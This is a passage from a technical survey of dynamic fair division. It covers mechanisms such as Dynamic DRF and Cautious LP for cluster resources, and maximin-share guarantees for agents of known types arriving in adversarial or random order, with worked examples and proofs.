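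Dynamic DRF is also strategyproof. Suppose a user could gain by lying, and let $k$ be the first step at which she gains. She would then hold more of every resource than if she had told the truth, and Kash and colleagues show that nobody else would hold less. But under truthful reports the users together hold $k/n$ of some resource, which is the most the mechanism allows at step $k$, so her lie would put them over the limit.

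This argument holds only if every user needs some of every resource. If some demands can be zero, neither Dynamic DRF nor Dynamic Dictatorship is strategyproof. In an example with four users and three resources, the first user under Dynamic Dictatorship exaggerates her need for one resource. Her dominant share at step 2 falls from 1/2 to 1/4, but she finishes with 5/8 instead of 1/2. Kash and colleagues could not determine whether any mechanism combines strategyproofness with sharing incentives and DPO when zero demands are allowed.

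### Holding resources back

The second approach keeps full envy-freeness and weakens DPO. The cluster could avoid all envy by waiting until everyone had arrived and then running DRF, but its resources would sit idle until then. Kash and colleagues asked how much the cluster can give out at each step without risking envy later. Their relaxed property, cautious DPO, compares the current allocation only with allocations that the cluster could later extend without creating envy, whatever the remaining users demand.

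Kash and colleagues showed that the cluster can check this by considering only a small number of the infinitely many possible futures, those in which all the remaining users are copies of one user who is already present. To avoid envying the present users, a newcomer never needs more of any resource than the largest amount any of them holds. The remaining users therefore need the most of a resource when they are all copies of the user who holds the most of it.

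If $k$ users are present with dominant shares $x_i$, the cluster must satisfy

$$\sum_{i\le k}x_i\,d_{ir}+(n-k)\,x_t\,d_{tr}\le 1$$

for every present user $t$ and every resource $r$. The second term sets aside enough for $n-k$ copies of user $t$.

The mechanism Cautious LP uses these conditions in place of the $k/n$ limits. It first gives an arriving user enough that she envies no one. It then raises the smallest dominant shares together, as Dynamic DRF does, until one of the conditions becomes tight. Cautious LP satisfies sharing incentives, full envy-freeness, strategyproofness and cautious DPO. Cautious LP and Dynamic DRF both run in polynomial time.

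In the three-user example, the cluster has to leave room for a third user with the same demands as user 1 or user 2. If users 1 and 2 each have a dominant share of $x$, a copy of user 1 would bring the total use of the first resource to $x+x/9+x$. The largest safe share is therefore 9/19, and user 3 also gets 9/19 when she arrives. The dominant shares under all four mechanisms are as follows.

| Mechanism | After user 2 arrives | After user 3 arrives |
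|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Dynamic Dictatorship | 63%, 33% | 63%, 33%, 33% |
| Dynamic DRF | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60%, 33% |
| Cautious LP | 47%, 47% | 47%, 47%, 47% |

At step 2, Cautious LP gives users 1 and 2 less than Dynamic DRF does, leaving 47% of each resource idle instead of 33%. This makes user 3 much better off. She gets 47%, the same share DRF would have given each user if all three had been present from the start.

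### A test on Google workloads

Kash and colleagues tested both mechanisms on a seven-hour trace of workloads from a Google computing cluster. Each task in the trace ran on one machine and used memory and one or more processor cores, so the data fit a model with two resources. The researchers drew the demands of 20 or 100 users at random from the trace, simulated the users' arrivals and averaged 1,000 simulations for each data point.

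They measured both the sum and the minimum of the dominant shares of the users present. They compared these with the best results an allocator could achieve if it knew all future demands and had to avoid envy only for those demands.

The two mechanisms produced nearly identical sums but treated the worst-off user differently. Dynamic DRF gave her more in the early steps, when Cautious LP was still holding resources in reserve. Later, Cautious LP gave her more, because Dynamic DRF had fewer resources left for newcomers. By the last step, Cautious LP had brought the smallest share close to the best possible value. The pattern was the same with 20 users and with 100.

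On these workloads, caution reduced the total only slightly and helped the users who ended up worst off. Early users still had to wait for some of their resources. The simulations drew users at random, so they show typical performance rather than what happens when the worst possible user arrives next. Neither measure counts envy, which Dynamic DRF allows in order to give early users more resources.

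### Indivisible tasks

In the model so far, a user with half the resources for a task can run half the task. Parkes and colleagues studied the case where only complete tasks have value. Processor time and memory are still divisible, but a user's utility is now the number of whole tasks she can run.

Pareto optimality can force envy even when everyone is present. If two users each need the whole cluster for one task, it requires giving everything to one of them, and the other will envy her. Parkes and colleagues therefore adapted EF1 to tasks by requiring that any envy disappear if we remove the resources for one of the envious user's tasks from the other user's bundle. They designed a mechanism that combines this standard with Pareto optimality and sharing incentives, and proved that no mechanism can have all three properties and also be strategyproof. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible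 Goods under Leontief Preferences* (2026) proves that the adapted EF1 and Pareto optimality are also compatible when resources come in whole units.

Kash and colleagues remark in their discussion section that when users arrive over time and tasks are indivisible, even forward envy-freeness (no user envies one who arrived later) is incompatible with dynamic Pareto optimality (DPO). They write that this "can be shown" but give no proof.

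As stated, the remark needs an extra condition. Suppose each arriving user takes enough resources to run as many whole tasks as still fit. Too little then remains for even one more of her tasks, so she will never envy anyone who arrives later. DPO holds too, because nobody could run more tasks unless an earlier user ran fewer. This method resembles Walsh's rule of giving the whole cake to the first arrival. It violates sharing incentives because later users may get nothing.

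If we also require sharing incentives, the conflict arises even with a single resource. Suppose three users arrive in turn, with tasks that need 70%, 50% and 100% of the resource.

1. The cluster can give out at most 1/3 of the resource at step 1 and 2/3 at step 2, because each later user might have a task that needs exactly 1/3.
2. User 1 therefore can't run her task at either step. User 2 can run hers at step 2, so DPO requires the cluster to give her 50%.
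3. When user 3 arrives, neither she nor user 1 can run a task with the half that remains. User 2 can run a second one, so DPO requires the cluster to give her that half as well.

User 1 now envies user 2, who arrived later and holds more than enough for user 1's task. But if we remove 70% of the resource from user 2's bundle, the remaining 30% is useless to user 1, so the adapted EF1 allows this envy. Kash and colleagues left open which weaker forms of envy-freeness are possible with indivisible tasks. Slides for a talk on the work, *Dynamic Fair Division of Multiple Resources* (2013), also list indivisible tasks, departures and reallocation as open questions.

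### Departures and returns

Kash and colleagues describe departures as easy to handle if users never return. The cluster can distribute the freed resources as it would new entitlements, for example with Dynamic DRF. This preserves sharing incentives, dynamic envy-freeness and DPO, but they did not determine whether it is strategyproof.

They write that departures followed by returns lead to "daunting impossibilities", but they state no theorem. In a simple case, two users each hold half of a cluster with one resource, and user 2 leaves. If the cluster gives the free half to user 1, nothing remains for user 2 when she returns. If it reserves that half for her, half the cluster stays idle, perhaps permanently. A user whose demands change creates a similar problem, because the change is equivalent to leaving and immediately returning with new demands.

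Kash and colleagues were still optimistic that their mechanisms would work well in practice. Mechanisms designed for a fixed group of users had already performed well in clusters where users come and go, and the researchers expected theirs to do better.

### What carries over to indivisible goods

None of the paper's theorems concerns indivisible goods with additive valuations, but the conflict between envy-freeness and DPO has a close counterpart there if goods come in identical copies. Suppose a depot has 30 tents and 30 stoves for three households. Household 1 values only tents, and household 2 values only stoves. Once both have arrived, they are entitled to two-thirds of the goods, or 20 tents and 20 stoves. Household 1 could take all 20 tents and household 2 all 20 stoves, so DPO requires at least one of them to have 20 or more of the goods it values. Suppose household 1 has 20 tents.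 If household 3 also values only tents, it gets at most ten. EF1 fails because household 3 would still envy household 1 after one of household 1's tents was removed, leaving 19.

In the same example, with 30 tents and three households, household 3 can receive its full maximin share (MMS) of ten tents. A good MMS guarantee may therefore still be possible even when EF1 and DPO conflict.

If every good is unique, DPO no longer has a clear meaning, because an indivisible good such as a tent can't be split into fractional shares. The theorem's other half adds nothing new here, since exact envy-freeness may be impossible even when everyone is present.

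The remark about indivisible tasks applies less directly to additive goods. The conflict in the example above arises because 50% of the resource is worthless to a user who needs 70%, and additive valuations have no such thresholds. The difficulty with returning users doesn't apply to the relief depot either, because households keep their goods and nothing goes back into stock.

The two models also require early decisions for different reasons. Cluster users stay and can receive more later, so a mechanism that had to be fair only at the end could wait for everyone to arrive before dividing the resources. Sharing incentives and DPO rule this out by requiring the cluster to give out resources at every step. The agent-arrival model doesn't allow waiting, so Kulkarni and colleagues' negative result needs no efficiency requirement.

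## Arrivals of known types in the worst order

The relief depot can avoid that negative result if it knows something about the households still to come. Requests after a disaster often fall into a few categories, such as families with infants or people whose homes have lost power. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore assume that each agent belongs to one of $k$ types, each with an additive valuation. The allocator knows these valuations, the goods and the number of agents $n$, but an adversary chooses each arriving agent's type and may use a type many times or never.

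Even a complete list of types doesn't always allow full maximin shares. In the opening example of Zhou's paper, two agents share four goods. An agent of one type values every good at 1, so her maximin share is 2. For each of the six pairs of goods, the list also includes a type of agent who values only those two goods, at 1 each, so her maximin share is 1.

Suppose the agent who values everything arrives first. If she gets two goods, the next agent may value exactly those two and get nothing she values. If she gets one, she has half her maximin share. Either way, one agent gets at most half her share. If both agents were present at once, the allocator could give the second agent one of the two goods she values and still have three for the first.

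The loss can grow with the number of types on the list. Six goods form 15 pairs, so a list of 16 types can limit the first agent to a third of her share. With 100 goods and all 4,950 pairs on the list, the limit is 1/50 of her share, the same as with no list.

### Reserving overlapping bundles

Kulkarni and colleagues designed an algorithm that guarantees every agent at least $1/k$ of her maximin share, where $k$ is the number of types, however many agents and goods there are. With ten types and 1,000 goods, every agent gets at least a tenth of her share. Without a list of the types, the best guarantee for two agents is 0.2%.

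The algorithm first rescales the valuations. For each type, it finds a division of the goods into $n$ bundles that achieves the maximin share, then scales the values inside each bundle so that the bundle is worth 1. All the goods together are then worth $n$ to an agent of any type, and no good is worth more than 1. Any set of goods worth $1/k$ on the new scale is worth at least $1/k$ of the maximin share on the old one. Finding such a division exactly is hard, but a fast approximation reduces the final guarantee only slightly.

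The allocator cannot simply prepare for $n$ agents of every type on the list by dividing the goods among $nk$ imaginary agents, because adding imaginary agents can reduce a real agent's maximin share to 0. For example, an agent who values exactly $n$ goods has a maximin share of 1 good among $n$ agents but 0 among $n+1$.

The other plan is to reserve $n$ bundles for each type before anyone arrives, each worth at least $1/k$ to that type. A bundle may be in several types' reserves, since only one agent will take it. If such reserves existed, they would be enough, because each arrival would remove at most one bundle from any type's reserve. But reserving bundles for one type can use up too much of another type's value.

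For example, suppose there are two types, ten agents and 30 goods. Type 1 values 20 large goods at just under 1/2 each and ten tiny goods at almost nothing. The allocator might prepare ten bundles for type 2 by putting all the tiny goods in one bundle and a single large good in each of the other nine. None of these bundles is worth 1/2 to type 1. Only 11 large goods remain, and type 1 needs two per bundle, so the allocator can make at most five bundles for type 1 instead of ten.

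Kulkarni and colleagues solve this by building the reserves gradually.

1. Before anyone arrives, the algorithm reserves for each type the single goods worth at least $1/k$ to it, up to $n$ of them. Several types may have the same good in reserve.
2. When an agent arrives, she gets any bundle from her type's reserve. The algorithm deletes that bundle from all the other reserves.
3. If her type's reserve is empty, the algorithm fills a bag with unreserved goods until the bag is worth $1/k$ to some type whose reserve isn't full. A reserve is full when it has one bundle for every agent still to come. If the bag is worth $1/k$ to the arriving agent, she takes it. Otherwise the bag goes into the reserve of every unfilled type that values it enough, and the algorithm starts another bag.
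4. After each arrival, the algorithm releases surplus bundles so that no reserve has more bundles than there are agents left.

Suppose three agents share nine goods. Type A values each good at 1/3, and type B values goods 1, 2 and 3 at 1 each and the rest at 0. Both maximin shares are 1, so the target is 1/2. The algorithm first reserves goods 1, 2 and 3 for type B. If a type A agent arrives, she gets goods 4 and 5, worth 2/3. Only two agents remain, so the algorithm releases good 3. Another type A agent could then take goods 3 and 6, after which the algorithm would release good 2. The last agent gets good 1 if she is type B, or goods 2 and 7 if she is type A.

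The proof that this always works has two parts. The first is that when $r$ agents remain, the remaining goods are worth at least $r$ to every type whose reserve isn't full. This holds at the start, when the goods are worth $n$, and it continues to hold because each departing agent takes a bundle worth at most 1 to such a type. A single good is never worth more than 1. A bag was worth less than $1/k$ before its last good was added, and that good was also worth less than $1/k$, because step 1 had already reserved the more valuable ones. The bag is therefore worth less than $2/k$, which is at most 1 when there are at least two types.

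The second part shows that the algorithm can always fill a bag for an agent whose type has nothing in reserve. If $r$ agents remain, including her, the remaining goods are worth at least $r$ to her. The other $k-1$ types have at most $r$ bundles each in reserve. Each of these is worth less than $1/k$ to her, or it would be in her own type's reserve too. The unreserved goods are therefore worth at least

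$$r-\frac{r(k-1)}{k}=\frac{r}{k}\ge\frac1k.$$

The guarantee falls to $1/k$ because the algorithm allows for the possibility that all the remaining agents will be of the same type, whichever type that is. The other $k-1$ types may then tie up nearly everything an arriving agent values, in bundles each slightly too small for her.

The list can be approximate. If every listed value is within a factor $\beta$ of the true one, a guarantee of $\alpha$ falls to $\alpha/\beta^2$. With $\beta = 1.1$, the guarantee falls by about 17%. Kulkarni and colleagues left open whether known types also make good approximations of EF1 or PROP1 possible.

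### An upper bound from pairs

Kulkarni and colleagues also proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt k-2}$$

of the maximin share when $k>4$. Their construction extends the four-good example to any even number of agents. In effect, it replaces each good with a block of $n/2$ goods. One type values everything, and each of the others values the goods in two of the blocks, $n$ goods in all.

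Suppose there are $2p$ blocks and a type for each pair of blocks. The agent who values everything arrives first, with a maximin share of $p$. If she gets two goods, some type values both, whether they are in the same block or different ones. The adversary then makes all $n-1$ remaining agents that type. Only $n-2$ of the goods they value are left, so at least one of them gets nothing. The first agent can therefore have only one good, which is $1/p$ of her share.

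This argument requires $1+p(2p-1)$ types. Kulkarni and colleagues set $p$ to about $\sqrt k/2$, which uses only about half of the $k$ types when $k$ is large. Zhou counted the types exactly and found that $p$ can be about $\sqrt{k/2}$, which lowers the bound to about $\sqrt2/\sqrt k$. With 100 types, for example, $p$ can be 7 instead of 5.

All the valuations in the construction are binary. When everyone is present, an allocator can give agents with binary valuations their full maximin shares, so the whole loss comes from not knowing who will arrive. Kulkarni and colleagues left a wide gap between their guarantee and their upper bound. With 10,000 types, their algorithm guarantees agents 1/10,000 of their maximin shares, and the upper bound is about 1/49.

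### The truncated proportional share

In November 2026 Zhou showed that the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, the same rate as the upper bound. Zhou's algorithm, Single-or-Select, is designed to give each agent a fraction of a share slightly larger than the maximin share.

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations*, introduced this share to correct a defect of the proportional share. If two agents want the only good, each has a proportional share of half its value, yet one of them must get nothing. The proportional share counts the full value of the good, although a good can go to only one agent. The truncated proportional share, or TPS, caps the value of each good at the share itself:

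$$\mathrm{TPS}_i=\max\Big\{y\ge 0:\ \sum_{g\in M}\min\{v_i(g),y\}\ge ny\Big\}.$$

In an example from their paper, one of four agents values five goods at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Her proportional share is 20/4, or 5. Capping the values at 5 gives a total of 19, less than the 20 that four shares of 5 would require. Capping them at 4.5 gives 18, exactly four times 4.5, so her TPS is 4.5. Her maximin share is 4, because the best division puts the goods worth 2 and 3 together and leaves the good worth 4 in a bundle of its own.

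A quick way to compute the TPS is to repeatedly remove the most valuable remaining good together with one agent, and take the smallest average value per agent along the way. In the example, the averages are 5, about 4.67, 4.5 and 5.

The TPS is never smaller than the maximin share. In a division that achieves the maximin share, every bundle is still worth at least that much after we cap each good's value at the share, so the capped values total at least $n$ times the share. An algorithm that guarantees a fraction of the TPS therefore guarantees at least the same fraction of the maximin share, without having to compute maximin shares, which is hard. Babaioff and colleagues also showed that the TPS is always less than twice the maximin share.

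### How Single-or-Select works

For each type, Single-or-Select divides each good's value by the type's TPS and caps the result at 1. These weights add up to $n$. The algorithm aims to give each agent a bundle of weight at least $1/(2h)$, where $h$ is a whole number close to $\sqrt{k/2}$ for very long lists. An agent whose TPS is 0 needs nothing. The algorithm treats the others as follows.

1. The last agent gets everything that remains.
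2. If some good has weight at least $1/(2h)$ for the arriving agent, she gets that good alone.
3. Otherwise the algorithm sorts the remaining goods from the heaviest to the lightest by her weights, cuts the list into buckets of equal size, and gives her one good from each full bucket.

Sorting limits how much she can lose in the third step. Suppose she values 12 goods at 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each bucket holds three, in that order. She gets $8+6+4+1=19$ if she receives the worst good from each bucket and 24 if she receives the best.

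In general, no good is heavier than the one she gets from the bucket before it. If buckets hold $H$ goods, then everything after the first bucket weighs at most $H$ times as much as her bundle. The first bucket weighs less than $H/(2h)$, since no single good reached her target. Suppose $r$ agents remain and nobody has received goods from buckets yet. Each earlier agent took at most one good, so the remaining goods still weigh at least $r$ to her. If $H=hr$, her bundle weighs at least

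$$\frac{r}{hr}-\frac1{2h}=\frac1{2h}.$$

She reaches her target no matter which good she gets from each bucket, so the algorithm can choose the goods whose removal harms later agents least. Zhou adapted the buckets from Chawla and colleagues' lottery algorithm, which chooses the good from each bucket at random.

### Why pairs of goods produce the square root

The danger is easiest to see when two agents are left and no agent up to and including the current one has received goods from buckets. For every type, the remaining goods weigh at least 2, and the algorithm ignores any weight above 2. The last agent will get everything that remains and needs a weight of only $1/(2h)$, so the current agent's bundle can harm the last agent only if it removes almost all of those 2 units. No good weighs more than 1, so such a bundle would have to contain at least two goods that matter to the last agent.

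Imagine drawing one good at random from each bucket. Each bucket holds $2h$ goods, so the draws remove at most $1/h$ units of weight from any type on average. To remove nearly 2 units, however, at least two draws must go badly. The probability of that is at most about $1/(2h^2)$ for each type, and at most about

$$\frac{k}{2h^2}$$

for all $k$ types together. If $h$ is slightly larger than $\sqrt{k/2}$, this is less than 1, so at least one possible bundle leaves enough for every type. If one bad draw could ruin a type, the probability would be about $1/h$ per type, $h$ would have to be about $k$, and the guarantee would be no better in order than $1/k$.

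The upper bound also depends on pairs. About $\sqrt{2k}$ goods form $k$ pairs, so a list of $k$ types can make every pair dangerous. An agent who values all these goods can safely receive only one of them, but with two agents her maximin share is about half of them, or $\sqrt{k/2}$.

To find a safe bundle without a lottery, Zhou gives each possible bundle a danger score. For each type, the main part of the score multiplies the weights of each pair of goods in the bundle and adds up the products. The algorithm goes through the buckets in order. For each good in a bucket, it computes the average score if the goods from later buckets were drawn at random, and it keeps the good with the lowest average. That average is no higher than the average across the whole bucket, so the expected score never rises, and the final bundle scores no higher than a random bundle does on average.

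Harm can also build up if many agents receive goods from buckets, so the algorithm tracks how much weight each type has lost this way and also uses this record in the score. Let $s$ be the number of agents who have already received goods from buckets. Zhou proves that, until the last agent arrives, the remaining goods weigh more than $(r+s)/4$ for every type. After the first agent uses buckets, the algorithm makes the buckets four times narrower relative to $r+s$, so later agents receive more goods and still reach the target. Zhou also proves that enough goods always remain for the last agent.

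### What the guarantee is worth

The full proof requires a fairly large $h$:

$$h=4\left(53+\left\lceil\sqrt{k/32}\right\rceil\right)\le\sqrt{k/2}+216.$$

Single-or-Select therefore guarantees at least $1/(\sqrt{2k}+432)$ of the TPS. Because of the large constant, its guarantee of $1/(2h)$ exceeds $1/k$ only when $k\ge457$. Zhou also analysed a variant that uses the same relative bucket width throughout. It guarantees $1/(6\lceil2\sqrt k\rceil)$ when there are at least four types, and this guarantee is the largest of the three from 151 to 1,640 types, apart from ties.

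| Types | Kulkarni and colleagues | One bucket width | Single-or-Select | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/7 | 1/36 | 1/432 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/120 | 1/440 | 1/7 |
| 256 | 1/256 | 1/192 | 1/448 | 1/11 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/384 | 1/472 | 1/22 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,200 | 1/568 | 1/70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/12,000 | 1/1,840 | 1/707 |

For a depot with 20 or 100 categories of household, the older algorithm still gives the best general guarantee. Zhou's result matters more for showing how slowly the best possible guarantee falls when the list of categories is very long. Making such a list four times longer reduces the guarantee by a factor of about two, up to constant factors, whereas $1/k$ would fall by a factor of four.

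Even for very long lists, the upper bound is twice the guarantee. The algorithm loses this factor of two because it has to satisfy both agents who take a single good and agents who get goods from buckets. The sorted buckets would give $1/h$ if every good were tiny, but an agent may value some goods at just below the target, which can halve that bound. Zhou leaves open whether a better algorithm can reach the upper bound.

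All these figures describe the worst possible list, and an allocator may do much better with a particular list. For a small problem, she can find the best policy by working backwards from the last arrival. An allocation is safe if, whatever type comes next, some bundle satisfies that agent and leaves another safe allocation. The number of cases grows too quickly for this method to work with large stocks.

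The dependence on $k$ also disappears in some related models. When the types are drawn at random, Kulkarni and colleagues can guarantee nearly half of the maximin share with high probability under certain conditions. For tasks that cost 0 or 1, Li and colleagues keep every agent's cost within three times her maximin share when there are no more types than agents.

### Two arrivals with binary values

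For two agents with binary valuations, Zhou found the exact answer for every $k$. With up to six types, both agents can have their full maximin shares. With seven or more, the best fraction is $1/p$, where $p$ is the largest whole number that satisfies

$$1+p(2p-1)\le k.$$

The best fraction is therefore 1/2 for 7 to 15 types, 1/3 for 16 to 28 and 1/4 for 29 to 45. No list of binary types is worse for two agents than a list of all the pairs.

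With six types, any of the other five may follow the first agent. She needs half the goods she values, rounded down. For each good she values, the allocator notes which of the other five types also value it. If every type that values a lamp also values a tent, the allocator can give her the lamp and reserve the tent, because any type that loses the lamp still has the tent. The allocator repeats this until no such pair is left.

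For any two goods that are still unpaired, each is valued by some type that does not value the other. At most ten goods can remain unpaired. Zhou used a computer to check all 7,581 possible collections of this kind. In each one, the first agent can take half of the goods, rounded down, without taking more than half of any other type's goods, rounded up. That leaves every possible second agent her full maximin share.

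This stops working with a sixth other type, as the four-good example shows. Three of these types value each good, and no two goods are valued by the same three. The allocator therefore can't pair up any of the goods, and whichever two the first agent takes, some other type values only those two.

With seven or more types, each agent needs only $1/p$ of her maximin share. For every type that could be left with too little, the allocator marks separate pairs of goods that the type values, one pair for each good the type needs. The first agent may take at most one good from each marked pair. Zhou proves that few enough pairs are marked for the first agent to get all the goods she needs.

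Zhou also used the proof checker Lean to verify the 7,581 cases, the paper's other numbered results, and Kulkarni and colleagues' $1/k$ guarantee. Zhou used the AI models GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra to explore approaches and to draft and revise proofs.

### Two types with arbitrary additive values

With two types and two agents, both agents can always get their full maximin shares, even when values aren't binary. The allocator divides the goods into two bundles that are each worth at least the first agent's maximin share to her, and gives her the one that the other type values less. If the second agent is of the same type, the remaining bundle is worth at least her maximin share. If she is of the other type, she gets at least half of her total value, which is at least her maximin share.

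With three agents, the best guarantee is exactly 9/10. Zhou proves the upper bound with an example of eight goods, and the following version works the same way.

| | Goods 1, 2, 3 | Goods 4, 5, 6 | Goods 7, 8 | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 7, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 4 | 9 |
| Type B | 7, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 10 |

All the values are whole numbers, so to guarantee more than 9/10, the allocator must give each type A agent at least 9 and each type B agent at least 10. Suppose a type A agent arrives first. If two more type A agents follow, each of the three must get exactly 9. This is possible only if each agent gets one of the three groups in the table, so the first agent must get one of these groups.

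If two type B agents follow instead, each of these choices fails. Without goods 1 to 3, type B's values are 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6. Any bundle worth at least 10 must be worth at least 12, so two such bundles need a total of 24, but the total is 21. Without goods 4 to 6, the values are 7, 1, 1, 6 and 6, which cannot be split into bundles worth 10 and 11. Without goods 7 and 8, the total is 18, which is less than the 20 needed.

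The allocator could satisfy everyone in either case if she knew who was coming. If two type B agents were coming next, she would give the first agent goods 1 and 4, worth 10 to that agent, and split the rest into two bundles worth 10 each to type B. The two types disagree on only two of the eight goods, but that is enough to leave someone a tenth short of her share.

To guarantee 9/10 with three agents, Zhou takes a division into three bundles that achieves the first agent's maximin share. At least one of these bundles can go to her and still leave two bundles worth 9/10 of the other type's maximin share. The allocator can then serve the last two agents much as in the case of two arrivals. The proof builds on *Improved maximin fair allocation of indivisible items to three agents* (Feige and Norkin, 2022), which proved that 11/12 is always attainable when all three agents are present.

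For larger groups, the exact answer is still unknown.

| Agents | Best known guarantee | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 27/40 | 9/10 |
| Any number | 4/7 | 9/10 |

The upper bound of 9/10 applies to all groups of three or more agents, because we can add an agent to any hard example, along with one good worth exactly a maximin share to each type, without making the problem easier.

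The guarantee of 4/7 depends on having only one other type to protect. Zhou measures values in units of the target and rounds each good's value down to a score of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, or 1/3, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Goods with these scores can be combined into bundles that score exactly 1. The algorithm ensures that when $r$ agents remain, the remaining goods score at least $r$ for both types.

When an agent arrives, the algorithm prepares $r$ separate bundles, any of which would satisfy her and leave a score of at least $r-1$ for her own type. It gives her the bundle with the lowest score for the other type. That bundle takes at most $1/r$ of the other type's total score, so at least $r-1$ remains. With three types, this choice might fail because the bundle with the lowest score for one of the other types may take too much of the third type's score.

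Rounding reduces the guarantee to 4/7 of the maximin share. A good worth just under 1 may score only 1/2, and a smaller good may score only about two thirds of its value. A bundle worth nearly 7/4 may therefore score less than 1, but a bundle worth 7/4 or more always scores at least 1, so the algorithm can set its target at 4/7 of the maximin share. On some examples it gives an agent barely more than this target, so a better guarantee would require a different rule.

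The allocator can do better when all the agents are present and she knows how many there are of each type. *Improved MMS Approximations for Few Agent Types* (Garg and Shahkar, 2025) guarantees 4/5 of the maximin share for two types. The method starts from a division that suits the larger type, then gives that type the bundles the other type values least. An allocator who serves agents as they arrive doesn't know which type will be larger. The paper also guarantees 16/21 for three types, although the general guarantee of 7/9 is now slightly better.

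Two types can cause some loss even when everyone is present. Zhou points out that Ezra and Garbuz's example with four agents, where someone gets at most 20/21 of her share, has only two types. By the November 2026 theorem of Lin and colleagues and of Feige and Grinberg, the worst possible loss when everyone is present shrinks toward zero as the group grows. But the upper bound of 9/10 for agents who arrive in turn holds for groups of any size. Zhou leaves open whether that bound is already lower for four agents.

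## Arrivals drawn at random from known types

An algorithm designed for the worst arrival order must handle any mix of types, even if all the remaining households have the same type. Relief staff can often estimate the mix in advance. If records of past floods suggest that about 60% of households will have infants, staff can plan for that share. Kulkarni and colleagues model this by drawing each agent's type independently from a distribution in which type $i$ has probability $p_i$. The allocator still knows the goods, the $k$ valuations and the number of agents $n$.

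In a large group, the number of type $i$ agents is close to $np_i$. Its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{np_i}$, which grows more slowly than $np_i$ itself. The allocator can therefore reserve a few more separate bundles for each type than she expects to need before anyone arrives, and the total will be only slightly above $n$. To cover every possible mix of types, she would need $n$ separate bundles for each type, or $kn$ in all.

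### A plan for two types

Suppose 1,000 households will arrive, each of type A with probability 60% and type B with probability 40%. As before, the allocator scales the values so that each type's maximin share is 1 and the whole stock is worth 1,000 to each type. Suppose also that every good is worth less than 0.45 to both types.

She expects 600 type A households and 400 of type B, each with a standard deviation of about 15. If she reserves 650 bundles for type A and 450 for type B, either reserve will run out about 0.1% of the time.

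To make the 1,100 bundles, she fills a bag until it is worth at least 0.45 to some type whose reserve is not yet full, then adds the bag to that reserve. As in the earlier uses of bag-filling, each bag is worth less than 0.9, twice the target, to any such type. The 1,100 bags therefore use up less than 990 of the 1,000 available, so she can always fill both reserves. With probability about 99.9%, every household gets at least 0.45 of its maximin share.

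The same method works with more types. For ten equally common types, 137 bundles per type keep the risk below 0.1%. The total of 1,370 bundles lowers the target to 0.36, which is still far above the 1/10 that the $1/k$ algorithm guarantees in the worst order. With 10,000 households, the target for ten types rises to almost 0.45. For any number of types, the target approaches 1/2 as the group grows.

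Random arrivals improve on the known guarantees only when there are three or more types. With two types, the $1/k$ algorithm already guarantees 1/2 in any order and Zhou's algorithm guarantees 4/7, both with certainty.

### Goods that are worth a bundle on their own

The example left out high-valued goods, which is what Kulkarni and colleagues call goods that meet the target by themselves. Such a good may be worth a full maximin share. If every bundle used 1 instead of 0.9, the stock would cover only 1,000 bundles, leaving none spare.

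Goods that every type values highly need separate treatment. Suppose the depot has 900 tents, and any household would accept a tent as its whole bundle. The staff could give one to each of the first 900 of 1,000 households, but the mix of types among the last 100 would be harder to predict. With 990 tents, only ten households would be left, and almost any mix would be possible.

The algorithm instead starts by dividing the stock into 1,000 bundles, each worth at least the maximin share to the most common type, here type A. At least 100 of these bundles contain no tent, and the algorithm reserves 100 of them for type A. It rearranges the rest into 900 bundles with one tent each, which suit any household. Type A households take the bundles without tents first. Once 100 type A households have arrived, every remaining bundle contains a tent, so the types of later arrivals don't matter. The plan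 fails only if fewer than 100 type A households arrive, and the staff expect 600.

If $C$ is the set of goods that are high-valued for every type and $p_1$ is the largest probability, the algorithm uses this method when

$$|C|\ge n\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)+n^{\varepsilon}\sqrt{np_1}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ sets the safety margin. The method works for any target up to the full maximin share, as long as the goods in $C$ meet that target.

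When $C$ is smaller, the algorithm gives each of the first $|C|$ agents one good from $C$ and plans for the $n'$ agents still to come.

1. It sets the size of each type's reserve at $n'p_i+n'^{\varepsilon}\sqrt{n'p_i}$, rounded down.
2. The types take turns. Each reserves single goods that are high-valued for it, until its reserve is full or no such goods remain.
3. The algorithm fills bags with the remaining goods, as in the two-type example, until every reserve is full.
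4. Each arriving agent takes a bundle from her type's reserve.

The order of turns in step 2 matters most for the type that goes last, because the others may take most of the goods it values highly. The algorithm looks for two types $i$ and $j$ such that at least $n'p_i/2$ goods are high-valued for $i$ but not for $j$. It then puts $i$ first and $j$ last, and the earlier types start with goods that are not high-valued for $j$.

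If no two types disagree that much, the rarest type goes last. The types then agree so closely that if the last type valued too many goods highly, every type would value some of those goods highly, and the algorithm has already given all such goods away. Either way, a type whose reserve is not yet full must have a certain amount of value in smaller goods. Each bag of smaller goods uses up slightly less than 1, and the value left over is enough for the spare bundles.

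### What the algorithm guarantees

The guarantee holds for any $\eta>0$, however small, once $n$ is large enough. Every agent in the same run then receives at least

$$\frac{1}{2(1+\eta)}$$

of her maximin share, except with a probability that shrinks faster than $e^{-n^{1.5\varepsilon}}$. The exponential comes from a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events can stray from its average. It shows that the number of type $i$ agents differs from $np_i$ by more than the order of $n^{\varepsilon}\sqrt{np_i}$ with a probability of order at most $e^{-n^{2\varepsilon}}$. The exponent in the final guarantee is smaller because the plan may cover only the last $n'$ agents.

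The rarest type must not be too rare. Its probability $p_k$ has to satisfy

$$p_k=\omega\!\left(\frac{n^{\varepsilon}k}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

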